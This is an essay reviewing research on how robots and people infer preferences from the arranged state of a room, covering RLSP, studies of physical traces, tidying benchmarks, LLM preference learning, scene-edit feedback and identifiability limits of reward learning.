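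Pan and Lin (2022), in *Backward Imitation and Forward Reinforcement Learning via Bi-directional Model Rollouts*, treat backward simulations as expert demonstrations and learn MuJoCo walking tasks from less data. *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion* (2023) trains a system to reach goals using a reverse policy and reverse dynamics, both of which Deep RLSP also uses. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) explains an agent's choices by adding a reverse model to DreamerV3, a modern system that learns to predict its environment from images. The tools that Lindner and Shah hoped for have therefore improved to some extent, but none of these three papers uses them to work out what a person wanted.

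A larger body of work learns from final states labelled as successes. *MURAL* (2021) trains a classifier to tell examples of success from the states its own policy reaches, and uses the estimated probability of success as the reward. Deep RLSP's update similarly raises the reward for one set of states and lowers it for those the current policy produces. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) skips the reward and learns directly which actions make success more likely later. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) gives a simulated arm one picture of a block in the correct bin. The arm learned without any rewards or demonstrations, first to move its hand, then to push the block, and finally to pick it up and place it.

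A learner can evidently learn a difficult task from one picture if it knows that the picture shows the goal. The robot in Alice's room lacks that knowledge, and a classifier trained on her room could reward the dust along with the intact vase. To tell the two apart, the robot needs a model of the past or evidence from more than one state. Some recent work on household robots uses evidence from several states. For example, *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) supplements a partly arranged room with earlier arrangements by the same person.

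## What people and household robots infer from arranged objects

People often draw conclusions from a single scene, without a simulator or any labelled examples. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) describes an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a mobile phone. Most people would guess that the receptionist is restless, has little to do and will be back soon, because few people leave a phone unattended for long. The paper proposes that people reach such conclusions by reconstructing what someone did and then asking what would explain it. RLSP does much the same for Alice's room, so it's worth knowing whether people do reason this way.

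### A pile of crumbs

The experiments use scenes much simpler than a reception desk. Each is a seven-by-seven grid representing a room with up to three doors, a possible goal in each of three corners, and sometimes walls. A pile of cookie crumbs on one square shows that somebody has walked through. Forty adults in the United States read in the instructions that this person was equally likely to have used any door and had gone directly to one of the goals. For each of 23 rooms, they used sliders to show how likely they thought each door and each goal was.

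The model has to find the probability of a door $d$ and a goal $g$, given the scene $s$. It adds up the paths $t$ that the person might have taken:

$$p(d, g \mid s) \propto p(d, g) \sum_{t} p(s \mid t)\, p(t \mid d, g)$$

The last factor is the probability that someone going from that door to that goal would take the path $t$. $p(s \mid t)$ is the probability that the path would leave these crumbs. It is zero if the path misses the crumbs' square and $1/|t|$ otherwise, where $|t|$ is the path's length. Chandra and colleagues, who cite both this work and Lindner and Shah's, use the same division by path length for snapshots.

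The model's probabilities correlated with the average human answers at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Lopez-Brau and colleagues had fixed the model's settings before collecting the data. They also trained a statistical shortcut on people's answers, using only the number of doors and the distances between the crumbs, the doors and the goals. It reached only 0.49 on the questions about goals, compared with 0.95 for the model. People's uncertainty also followed the model's, with their answers spread over several explanations when the crumbs fitted them about equally well.

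In a second experiment, another 40 people clicked on squares to draw the path they thought the person had taken. The share of drawings that ended at each goal, or began at each door, correlated at 0.89 with the slider answers from the first group. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that each participant had a range of possible paths in mind and drew one of them at random. But the same pattern could arise if each participant favoured a single path and those paths differed, so the result is better evidence about the group than about any individual.

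In a third experiment, participants saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been in the room. If no sensible path crosses both piles, the total for a single person is practically zero, so the answer must be two. The model's fit was weaker here, at 0.76, and worst in rooms where one explanation was only somewhat better than the other.

Like RLSP, this model treats better actions as more probable and sums over the possible unseen pasts. RLSP's evidence is the state of the whole room when Alice stops, which rules out any past that doesn't end in that state. Crumbs come from one moment of a walk whose end is not observed, so this model needs a separate account of how actions leave traces.

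The imagined walker is also far more efficient than RLSP's Alice. Each move loses 1 point, so a step in the wrong direction loses 2 points, counting the step back. At the model's setting, this makes a right step about 600,000 times as likely as a wrong one. In RLSP, the same difference in value would make the right step only about seven times as likely. Participants drew inefficient paths more often than the model did. They may think other people are a little less single-minded than the imagined walker, or they may have clicked carelessly.

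These experiments support the method of reasoning more than the conclusion that a robot needs to reach in Alice's room. There are at most nine combinations of door and goal, and the walker wants only to arrive quickly, so nobody had to infer that the walker was avoiding something on the way. *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023) lists the simple scenes and the narrow range of questions among the limitations of this work.

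### Knowing that somebody was there

RLSP assumes that Alice has been acting in the room, and participants in the crumb experiments were told that somebody had walked through. Outside an experiment, people have to notice for themselves that someone has been there. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews how they do it. Even infants associate the appearance of order with a person or another agent. Small mistakes also help people notice. In visual search tasks, they find a slightly crooked tower of blocks faster than a perfectly straight one, presumably because people stack blocks crookedly.

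Order is weaker evidence of human involvement when nature could have produced it. If gravity would have left objects equally orderly, people stop inferring that somebody was involved and may even infer that nobody was. RLSP needs a model of the room's dynamics for the same reason. A robot that took all order as a sign of human effort would wrongly infer that somebody had made a row of icicles under a gutter.

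Missing traces can be evidence too. If someone lifts an upturned cup full of rice and puts it back, some grains will probably stay on the table, but a cup with a few large stones may leave nothing behind. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that when children see no trace of an action, they consider how hard it would have been to avoid leaving one. The same reasoning explains why Alice's intact vase is informative but her unmarked carpet isn't.

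This ability may require combining knowledge of objects with knowledge of other minds, not just having both. Lopez-Brau points to vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators. Yet they fail to infer from fresh tracks that a python is in the nearby bush, or from a carcass in a tree that a leopard is close by, even after seeing the predator and the trace together. He suggests that the monkeys have both kinds of knowledge but cannot combine them.

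Children take some years to learn to combine several causes when explaining an object's position. In *Reading the room*, 72 children aged five to ten saw toys in high or low places, with or without other children who might compete for them, and inferred what the owner liked. A toy on the top shelf may be a favourite kept away from a little brother, but in an only child's room it may be one that nobody plays with. Six- and seven-year-olds considered both position and competition, as adults did. Younger children did not when explaining where a toy already was, although four- and five-year-olds in a second experiment could predict where an owner would put one. Reasoning from a result back to its causes was harder than predicting the result from the same causes.

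A robot should consider that an object's position may reflect who else uses the room as well as what its owner likes. RLSP models only one person, Alice, with one reward function, so it would have to explain an object on the top shelf by Alice's preference for keeping it high up.

### Objects placed for others to read

The traces discussed so far are by-products of what people were doing anyway, but people also leave objects as signals to others. Someone might leave a hat on a chair to reserve it. In Boston, people who have shovelled snow out of a parking space put a plastic chair there to show other drivers that they want the space back. A driver could easily move the chair, but it works because drivers understand why someone put it there and are willing to respect that.

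Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger model this with two people who never meet. One wants to influence which of two doors the other takes, and can put boulders in front of either. The person who arrives later sees the boulders and chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$U(a) = R(a) - C(a) + \kappa\, q(a)$$

$R(a)$ is how much she wants to go through that door, and $C(a)$ is the effort of getting past whatever is in front of it. $q(a)$ is her estimate of the probability that whoever placed the boulders wants her to go through it, and $\kappa$ is how much she cares about that person's wishes.

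As an invented example, suppose she prefers door B to door A by 3 points, and each boulder in front of B takes 1 point off it. If there is one boulder and she thinks it rolled there by itself, she still prefers B by 2 points. Someone who wanted to stop her using B would need four boulders. Suppose instead she knows somebody placed the single boulder, is 90 per cent sure it means "use the other door", and has a $\kappa$ of 10. The last term then adds 9 points to A and 1 to B, so she prefers A by 6. In Lopez-Brau's simulations, people who expect to be understood use a single boulder even when the other person strongly prefers the blocked door. People who don't expect to be understood build the smallest barrier that will work.

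Someone interpreting the signal infers the placer's wishes from how the scene changed, so they need to know what it looked like before, much as RLSP needs the starting state. Lopez-Brau acknowledges that in real life people would have only a rough expectation of how the scene looked before.

To compare the model with human judgement, he asked 80 people in the United States about farmers who place boulders to protect their pomegranates from hikers. Half were told that the hikers would think the boulders were natural obstacles, and half that the hikers would know a farmer had put them there. Everyone saw 27 maps with one, two or three boulders and judged how much the farmer expected hikers to want the fruit. The second group also judged how cooperative the farmer expected the hikers to be. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers, and 0.98 in a repeat of the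 study.

When hikers knew about the farmer, participants took a single boulder to mean that she expected the hikers to be cooperative, and three boulders to mean that she expected greedier and less considerate visitors. This complicates the idea, illustrated by the house of cards, that effort reveals how much someone cares. A farmer can express a strong preference with one boulder if she trusts people to understand it, and extra boulders mostly show that she lacks that trust.

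Lopez-Brau also removed parts of the model to find out which mattered. The correlation fell to 0.29 without the inconvenience to the hiker, but was still 0.91 without the farmer's effort. For signals of this kind, people seem to pay more attention to how an object gets in their way than to how much work it took to put it there.

Convention alone could explain some of these signals, since most people have learned what a traffic cone means. Lopez-Brau therefore used objects with no agreed meaning, such as a plant, a pile of books or a fishbowl on a string. Participants saw two doors, one with an object near it, and judged whether someone was telling them to use that door or avoid it. The table shows the percentage who chose avoidance.

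| Participants and objects | Object in the doorway | Object beside the door |
|---|---|---|
| 160 people in the US, unfamiliar signals | 87.5% | 60% |
| 133 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, unfamiliar signals | 86% | 30% |
| 60 people in the US, cones, tape and barriers | 100% | 93% |

The Tsimane', who live by farming and foraging in the Amazon, answered a slightly different question, which was whether the owner of a house wanted them to enter or stay away. In both countries, people usually took an unfamiliar object to mean "keep out" only when it was in the way. The position of a traffic cone hardly mattered, because people already knew what a cone meant. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner conclude that people can work out what a new signal means once and then remember it, without having to reason it out again.

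The US participants answered questions that presupposed someone was trying to tell them something. A robot that finds a broom across a doorway must first decide whether someone put it there as a message or it just fell over. Even if the robot concludes that Alice put it there, RLSP could misinterpret why. If "broom across the doorway" is one of its features, it would infer that she likes having a broom there. A robot sent to fetch something from that room might then step over the broom, leave it in place, and go in, even though Alice may have meant it to keep others out.

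To avoid this, the robot has to consider that Alice may have arranged the doorway to help whoever came next. It needs a value for $\kappa$ and a model of Alice that includes what she expects the robot to do. People already have some willingness to cooperate in such situations, but a designer has to build it into a robot.

### Scoring an arrangement without a past

People don't always reconstruct the events that left objects where they are. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that someone who sees a messy bedroom can call its owner disorganised without imagining how each sock reached the floor. Most robots that tidy rooms take a similar shortcut by learning which arrangements people consider tidy, without inferring how a room came to be as it is.

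In *My House, My Rules* (2021), Kapelyukh and Johns trained a neural network to summarise a person's taste as a short list of numbers, using scenes the person had arranged. In *Housekeep* (2022), Kant and colleagues built a benchmark in which a simulated robot has to find misplaced objects and put them away without instructions. They collected people's judgements about where objects would be in tidy and untidy houses.

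A model scores each place an object could go and turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential rule as Boltzmann-rational choice. In an invented example, a mug scores 3 for the kitchen cupboard, 1 for the desk and −2 for the floor, which gives probabilities of 88, 12 and under 1 per cent. If the numbers that summarise Alice's taste raise the score for her desk by 3, the desk rises to 73 per cent and the cupboard falls to 27.

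A half-tidied room helps in a similar way, because the finished part shows which rule the person is following. Suppose four books on a shelf run red, yellow, green, blue. If Alice sorts by colour in that order, the robot would expect this arrangement. If she sorts by author, the colours would fall in that order about once in 24 times. The arrangement is therefore about 24 times as likely if she sorts by colour, and the robot can place a fifth book without knowing how the other four got there.

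Scoring needs no dynamics, starting state or horizon, so it is practical in rooms that RLSP could never handle. But it relies on a label where RLSP relies on a simulated past: somebody has told the model that the training rooms were tidy. In an unlabelled room, the chair that Alice left by the bookcase after reaching for the top shelf looks like an example of where chairs go. The scores also reflect what was common in the training data, so they can't show by themselves that a position took effort or that carelessness would have changed it. A score for vases on tables wouldn't tell the robot how bad it would be to break one.

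### What language models add, and what they may replace

Large language models supply general knowledge about where things belong. A robot that has never seen a colander can use this knowledge to put it in a kitchen, without needing a thousand example houses. The knowledge is most useful when a single room provides little evidence of what people want. For the far-away vase that RLSP failed to protect, a language model could at least supply the fact that most people don't want their vases broken.

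The same knowledge can override what the room shows about its owner. Suppose a language model rates it 20 times as likely that someone keeps her mug in a cupboard as on a desk, and a robot finds Alice's mug on the desk. The mug would be there 80 per cent of the time if she keeps it on the desk, and 20 per cent of the time, when she is using it, if she keeps it in the cupboard. The observation therefore favours the desk by four to one, but the cupboard is still five times as likely overall, so the robot puts the mug away. It would keep doing so until it had found the mug on the desk on three separate occasions, when the desk would become the better guess.

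Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, measure how far general knowledge falls short in predicting personal preferences. In their tests, a language model receives a request and a list of possible actions, several of which satisfy the request, though the user prefers only one. For example, iced tea, water and coffee all satisfy "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", but a person who likes cold drinks with flavour would prefer the iced tea.

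Their system, CLIPR, learns such preferences by asking the user. A language model looks through a few sample requests, identifies how the options differ, and asks about the differences where it can't yet tell what the user prefers. It then writes the answers as short rules, such as "always serve drinks cold". If its accuracy later drops unexpectedly, it may ask again, but it keeps the revised rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions it has made since the last check.

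The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the user's preference, averaged over several language models. AmbiK is a set of ambiguous kitchen requests, and the Housekeep column uses data from the Housekeep benchmark. TidyBot, a 2023 system, has a language model summarise examples of a person's choices as rules.

| What the language model has to go on | AmbiK | Housekeep |
|---|---|---|
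| The request alone | 50.3 | 28.0 |
| Sample requests without the user's choices | 54.9 | 27.8 |
| Sample requests with the user's choices | 82.8 | 38.1 |
| TidyBot's rules | 75.3 | 35.5 |
| CLIPR's rules | 83.3 | 47.8 |

General knowledge alone matched the user in just over a quarter of the Housekeep cases, and seeing more sample requests made no difference on that benchmark. Information about the user's own choices helped. A room that someone has arranged is closest to the third and fourth rows, since each object in its place is an example of a choice. On AmbiK, such examples worked about as well as a conversation. On Housekeep, the conversation did about ten points better, but the size of this advantage is uncertain because CLIPR's results varied between language models with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

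Hyk and Saisubramanian chose datasets in which preferences are ambiguous, so the 28 per cent doesn't show how often general knowledge would be wrong in an ordinary house, where some choices are common to most households, such as keeping milk in the fridge. The tests also used labels to simulate the user's feedback, except in a separate study with 30 participants, in which CLIPR did better than the alternatives. The system assumes that preferences stay the same, while a robot that infers them from the current state of a room relies less on that assumption.

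Even CLIPR gets more than half of the Housekeep choices wrong. That is a reason for a robot that moves other people's belongings to leave an object where it is when general knowledge and the existing arrangement disagree. Alice may well have a reason for keeping her mug on the desk, and moving it by mistake would annoy her more than leaving it in the wrong place.

### Editing the scene while the robot's motion stays fixed

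A person can also rearrange objects specifically to teach a robot. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) is motivated by the limits of pushing a robot arm, which is the usual way to correct it. If Alice pushes the arm away from her laptop, she also moves it away from the cup beside the laptop and from the edge of the table, changes its posture and lengthens its path. Any of these changes could have been her goal. Pushing also can't express some preferences, such as "keep the cup away from the laptop", because moving the arm doesn't change where the two objects are relative to each other.

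Their alternative is to replay the same motion while the person changes the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Alice leaves the arm alone and slides the laptop out of its way. Neither the motion nor the cup's position has changed, so she must have been concerned about the laptop.

The method, FERRET, extends Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which teaches a robot a feature missing from its list. In FERL, the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from above the laptop to the far side of the table. The movement is recorded as a *feature trace*. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls steadily along each trace, with similar values at the start of every trace and similar values at the end. FERRET accepts traces in which the objects move instead of the arm. Ngui and colleagues collect the traces in extended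 reality, where a virtual arm can pass over a virtual laptop without risk and the person can swap a full cup for an empty one.

One version of FERRET, the relational model, describes the scene by the relation $r_o(x)$ between the robot's hand and each object $o$. This includes their relative position and distance, the type of object, and properties such as whether it is fragile, hot or open. A network $g$ scores each relation, and the model combines the scores into one feature:

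$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{softplus}\left(\tau \ln \sum_{o} \exp\left(g(r_o(x))/\tau\right)\right)$$

The logarithm of summed exponentials is a softened maximum, like the one in RLSP's equations. With $\tau = 0.5$, as in the experiments, a laptop that scores 2 and a cup that scores 0 combine to 2.01, so the object that matters most determines the result. The softplus function keeps the value above zero, and a final rescaling brings it between 0 and 1.

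The relational description shows why an edit helps. Moving the laptop 20 centimetres to the left changes the hand's relation to the laptop exactly as moving the hand 20 centimetres to the right would, but without also changing the hand's relation to the cup.

The other version is a graph network, which takes the objects' positions as input and learns the relevant relations, including those between objects. Ngui and colleagues tried two variants that differ in how they scale distances and in how many rounds of information pass between objects. They compared all three models with FERL in three tests. For each number of traces, they trained every model five times and compared the learned feature with the correct one across the arm's reach.

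In the simplest test, the robot had to keep its hand away from a laptop. All the models learned this from movements of the arm, though one of the graph networks needed more traces. With edits, FERL, whose input had too little information about the scene, learned at most a small patch of high values directly over the laptop, and the graph networks marked far too large an area as bad. Only the relational model learned much the same feature from both kinds of trace.

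In the next test, a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid stood beside the laptop. When the traces showed the arm moving, every model marked the area around both objects. When the traces showed the laptop moving away instead, the relational model learned something close to the correct feature. The graph networks again marked too wide an area, and FERL failed to connect the feature with the laptop at all. This comparison is the best evidence for the method because only the kind of feedback changed.

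In the last test, the robot was meant to avoid the laptop while carrying an open cup but not while carrying a closed one. The traces were arm movements, with an equal number of "no preference" traces for the closed cup, so the test evaluates the models but not learning from edits. FERL has no information about whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both. The graph networks had close to zero error with the closed cup, which may mean they are better at learning how a preference depends on an object's properties.

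The three researchers made all the traces themselves, so nobody knows yet whether untrained people would make edits as informative as these. They plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. None of the tests used an edit to teach a preference about two objects, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop, although the paper presents teaching such preferences as one of the main reasons for editing scenes.

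An edit is also ambiguous because it shows which object mattered but not which of its relations did. When Alice slides the laptop away from the arm, she also moves it farther from the cup and perhaps closer to a socket. The relational model avoids this problem by considering only relations with the robot's hand. The graph networks can represent the other relations too, which Ngui and colleagues note may make them less robust.

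Even so, an edit is much easier to interpret than a room with an unseen history. In RLSP's terms, the robot knows the starting state and the horizon is a single action, so there is only one past to consider. The robot also knows that Alice was responding to a particular motion she was watching, and that she meant it to learn from her response. If it had just found the laptop at the far end of the table, it would have to consider that she might have moved it to charge it, clear a space for lunch or get the sun off the screen.

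Edits could also help show how strong a preference is, which is hard to infer from an intact vase. If Alice moves the laptop only as far as she needs to, where she stops shows the distance at which the motion becomes acceptable to her. Ngui and colleagues plan to use such edits to estimate how much weight a feature should have relative to the cost of moving.

This requires Alice's attention, which inferring from the observed state doesn't. A robot that lives in her house could get part of the benefit without her attention by remembering how it left each room. If it put her mug in the cupboard last night and the mug is back on the desk this morning, it has a known starting state and only a few hours of changes to explain. She may just be drinking coffee, but if the mug is empty and back on the desk every morning, the robot should probably stop putting it away.

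## When the state gives misleading evidence about what people want

A mug that is back on Alice's desk every morning is evidence of her preferences only if she puts it there because she likes it there. Shah and colleagues' central claim, that people have already optimized their surroundings for what they want, depends on the same condition. A room can also reflect lack of time or money, bad habits, other people and the robot's own work. Unless RLSP's model includes these influences, it incorrectly infers Alice's preferences from their effects.

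### Wishes that people could not carry out

Lindner and Shah give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess is poor evidence of how clean he would like the room to be.

Bob's behaviour shows only how much he wants a tidy room compared with whatever else he could have done. Suppose, as an invented example, that each evening he either tidies, which is worth $c$ to him, or works, which is worth $k$, and that he tidies one evening in ten. Under the Boltzmann model,

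$$\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+e^{k}} = 0.1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = k - \ln 9 \approx k - 2.2$$

If the robot's model leaves out Bob's job and sets $k$ to 0, $c$ is −2.2 and he seems to dislike tidying. If his work is worth 4, $c$ is 1.8 and he would like a tidy room. The mess is the same in both cases, but the robot needs to know $c$ itself because it has no job of its own to keep it from tidying.

A lack of money can also make the state misleading. Suppose Alice would love a piano but can't afford one. If the robot's model assumes she could have bought a piano at any time, the robot will treat not seeing one as evidence that she doesn't want one. If the model includes her bank balance, the robot can infer that she couldn't have bought one, so the absence is no evidence either way. This prevents a false conclusion, but the robot still doesn't learn that she wants a piano.

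Unfinished plans can also mislead. Shah's example, from an online discussion in 2019, is a robot that arrives the day before Alice moves house and finds her living room full of packing boxes. RLSP assumes that her plans end when the robot arrives, so the boxes look like something she wanted for their own sake. Shah acknowledged that there was no good reason for this assumption. He and his colleagues had carried it over from work on demonstrations, where it is more reasonable, and noticed the mistake when the project was nearly done. If the model assumed that Alice would keep acting after the robot arrived, the robot could treat the boxes as a step towards something else, provided it knew that people move house.

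Lindner and Shah respond to Bob's case by saying that the state can reduce the supervision people have to provide but can't replace it. This seems right. The likely error is also fairly harmless if the robot uses the inferred reward only to decide what to leave alone, because it then leaves Bob's mess where it is and he can still ask it to tidy up.

### Wants that nobody had to act on

Shah and colleagues point out that RLSP would not infer that people need oxygen in the air, because the oxygen is there in spite of what people do. As with the carpets in Alice's room, the likelihood ratio is one to one, since the oxygen would be there whether or not people needed it.

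Shah has suggested that RLSP could even get a preference backwards and infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, presumably because they keep adding it. To avoid this, the robot's features have to include the heat and transport that people burn fuel to get. Otherwise RLSP may infer that people burn fuel because they want the carbon dioxide, just as it partly attributed a used battery to a dislike of batteries.

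Even features of a house that Alice did not create can be evidence of what she wants. She did nothing to create the daylight in her kitchen, but she could have blocked the window with a wardrobe, so the clear window is some evidence that she likes the light. A feature gives no evidence only when nothing she might ordinarily have done would have changed it.

Shah and colleagues think the problem matters little for household robots but may be important for more capable AI systems. One reason to agree is that such a system might be able to change things that no person ever could. The fact that people left those things alone isn't evidence that they wanted them left alone, because they had no way to change them. A penalty on lost options may help in such cases.

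### Habits and systematic mistakes

RLSP treats mistakes as random, but people often make the same mistake again and again. Shah discussed the consequence with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. If someone always goes wrong in the same situation, a Boltzmann model can explain this only as repeated chance errors or as a sign that she wants the result, and the second explanation will usually be more probable under the model.

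Suppose Alice keeps buying houseplants and forgetting to water them, and the robot finds twelve dead ones on the windowsill. If the model includes one choice per plant, to water it or not, an indifferent Alice would let all twelve die about once in 4,000 times. An Alice who prefers each plant dead by 2 points would do so about 22 per cent of the time. The dead plants are therefore evidence, by about 890 to one, that Alice likes dead plants rather than being indifferent, and they are even stronger evidence against her liking live ones.

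One possible reply is to learn people's biases along with their preferences. Shah and three colleagues tried this in a 2019 paper, which he describes in the interview. They assumed that a person has a planner, which turns her reward function and her situation into behaviour, and they trained a neural network to imitate it. Fitting the planner and the reward together without further assumptions gave rewards that were worth nothing on average. They therefore assumed that the planner is the same across similar tasks, and added one of two other assumptions. In one version, they knew the reward for some of the tasks and learned the planner from those. In the other, they started the network as a nearly perfect planner and let it change only as much as the behaviour required.

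Filan suggested that ignorance about people's biases might be a reason to keep the Boltzmann model, which assumes so little. Shah mostly agreed. A usable model has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann model does both. He still expected it to learn more slowly than a model with the right biases, and to reach wrong conclusions about systematic mistakes. A robot looking at one windowsill can hardly learn the biases, because it has no other tasks with known rewards, and it would be much easier to ask Alice whether she likes dead plants.

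A harmless habit can weaken the inference from the vase. This follows from the model, not from an experiment. RLSP assumes that an indifferent Alice chooses her route at random each time she passes, which is why ten passes produced a likelihood ratio of about 860. If she instead picks a route at random on her first day and keeps to it, the vase has a 50% chance of surviving no matter how long she lives there, so the ratio is at most two.

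The best remedy is to look at more objects. Suppose ten fragile things stand on ten different routes and Alice formed each habit separately. If she were indifferent to them and had an even chance of breaking each one, all ten would survive only once in 1,024 times. A house full of unbroken things is therefore much better evidence of care than one vase that has stood in the same place for years.

### People who are still learning

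RLSP also assumes that Alice knows from the start what she likes and how to get it. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) examine what happens when the person being observed is still learning.

In their simplest example, one action leads to an apple and another to a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the results are switched. Someone who already knows the odds reveals her taste by the action she picks, unless $\epsilon$ is 0.5, which makes the two actions equivalent. If she doesn't yet know the odds, her first choice is uninformative, but afterwards she tends to repeat an action that got her the fruit she likes and to abandon one that didn't. An observer can therefore infer her taste from how her behaviour changes, even when $\epsilon$ is 0.5.

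A robot that sees only the result loses much of this. Suppose $\epsilon$ is small and the robot finds the remains of two pieces of fruit in the bin. Two apple cores suggest that Alice tried an apple and stuck with it. One apple core and one banana skin suggest that she switched, but the robot can't tell which fruit came first, as it could from a recording. If $\epsilon$ were 0.5, even two apple cores would be no evidence of her preference, because the fruit she got would not depend on what she did.

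Giles and Chan also ran tests in a five-by-five gridworld with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time. When the observer modelled the demonstrator correctly, a settled demonstrator was more informative than a learner if both made few random errors, but a learner could be more informative if both made many. When the observer mistook a learner for a settled demonstrator, it gave the true reward a probability barely above 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations.

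The observer did not need to know exactly how the demonstrator learned. In one set of tests, a number between 0 and 1 controlled how much the demonstrator relied on rewards it had received rather than its own estimates of what would come next. When this number was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent for every value it assumed between 0 and 0.8. Accounting for the fact that the demonstrator was learning mattered more than modelling the details of that learning correctly. But the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may learn in ways these settings don't describe.

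The early demonstrations misled the observer most. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them. A household robot could similarly give less weight to what Alice did in her first weeks in a new home. But a single state rarely shows when she did each thing, so the robot may be unable to tell a juicer she regrets buying from one she has just discovered.

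More recent theory distinguishes what an observer can learn about a learner's favourite option from what it can learn about her other options. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer that sees the learner's choices but not her rewards. They first assume only that she has "no regret", meaning that her average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. The observer can do nearly as well as she does by assuming that her latest action is the best one. Its total loss is then at most one point more than the upper bound on hers.

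But the observer can't recover how good the other actions are. The proof uses a learner who always chooses the same action. The other actions might all be worthless, or they might be just as good and she never bothered to change. The observer can't tell these cases apart however long he watches, so no method can guarantee that its error will shrink.

The observer does better with a learner who makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on estimates that approach the truth. She keeps taking worse actions at a rate that depends on how much worse they are, so the observer can infer her rewards from her choices. If $\beta$ is 1 and she goes round the vase 88 per cent of the time, the difference in reward is $\ln(88/12)$, or about 2 points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks if the learner's estimates improve quickly enough. They also note that the assumption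 is a poor fit for people with limited rationality.

If Alice has never broken the vase, she looks like the learner in the counterexample, which is another reason to distrust any estimate of how much she would mind losing it.

### What no amount of behaviour can settle

Even with better models of mistakes and learning, an observer still has to choose between models. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns it into behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees at most $\pi$, and many pairs of $p$ and $R$ produce the same $\pi$. The table applies their argument to Alice's walk round the vase.

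| How Alice plans | What she wants | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Picks actions that serve her goals | The vase intact | Walks round it |
| Picks actions that defeat her goals | The vase broken | Walks round it |
| Follows a routine whatever her goals are | Nothing in particular | Walks round it |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual response to such results, does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few instructions. An Alice who wants the opposite and always fails is therefore about as simple as the real one, and the Alice with a routine and no wishes is among the simplest explanations. They also argue, without a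 formal proof, that a realistic account of a person is much longer, because it has to specify when and how strongly each of her biases operates.

If two explanations of Alice's behavior assign the same probabilities to her actions, they also assign the same probabilities to the possible final states, so neither watching her in more rooms nor seeing one finished room can distinguish them. RLSP avoids this problem by assuming that better actions are more likely. If $\beta$ were −1 instead of 1, RLSP would assume that worse actions are more likely and infer the opposite preferences, and nothing in the room could show which value was correct.

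Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative". They point out that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so people must share some of these assumptions. Shah also accepted Filan's objection that separating biases from preferences is impossible without extra assumptions. The assumption that people mostly act in favour of what they want is about as safe as any a robot can make, so there is little reason to worry that Alice secretly wants her vase broken. The theorem matters more for the dead plants and Bob's mess, where the right answer depends on exactly how competent or busy the robot takes someone to be.

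Some ambiguity would remain even if the robot had the right planner. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and a correct model of the person. For both of the Boltzmann-type planners they study, including the maximum causal entropy model that RLSP uses, two kinds of change cannot be detected from behaviour.

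One is moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If crossing the room topples a vase one time in ten, a penalty of 10 for toppling it and a flat penalty of 1 for every crossing lead to the same behaviour. The other is *potential shaping*, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

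Here $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Along any path, each place's number is added when Alice arrives and subtracted when she leaves, so the two cancel. Only the subtraction for the starting place remains, and it is the same whatever Alice does. If the observer sees trajectories instead of the full policy, rewards in places that nobody can reach can also change without affecting what the observer sees.

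Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything calculated from a policy is at least as ambiguous about the reward function as the policy itself. RLSP calculates the probability of each possible final state from Alice's policy, so the robot can't use a state to distinguish reward functions that it couldn't distinguish from her full policy. In practice it can distinguish far fewer than the full policy would allow, because it sees only one state, while the theorems assume unlimited data.

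The battery world already had this problem, and a small invented case shows how exact the tie can be. Suppose Alice crosses the room once, either through the vase or round it over a carpet. With weights $w_v$ for a broken vase and $w_c$ for crossing the carpet, she leaves the vase intact with probability

$$p(\text{intact}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,w_v-w_c}}$$

An Alice who dislikes broken vases and is indifferent to carpets ($w_v=-2$, $w_c=0$) leaves the vase intact 88 per cent of the time. So does an Alice who likes carpets and is indifferent to vases ($w_v=0$, $w_c=2$). A robot could not tell the two apart even after observing a thousand identical rooms, but in a room without a carpet, a robot with the second set of weights would have no reason to spare the vase.

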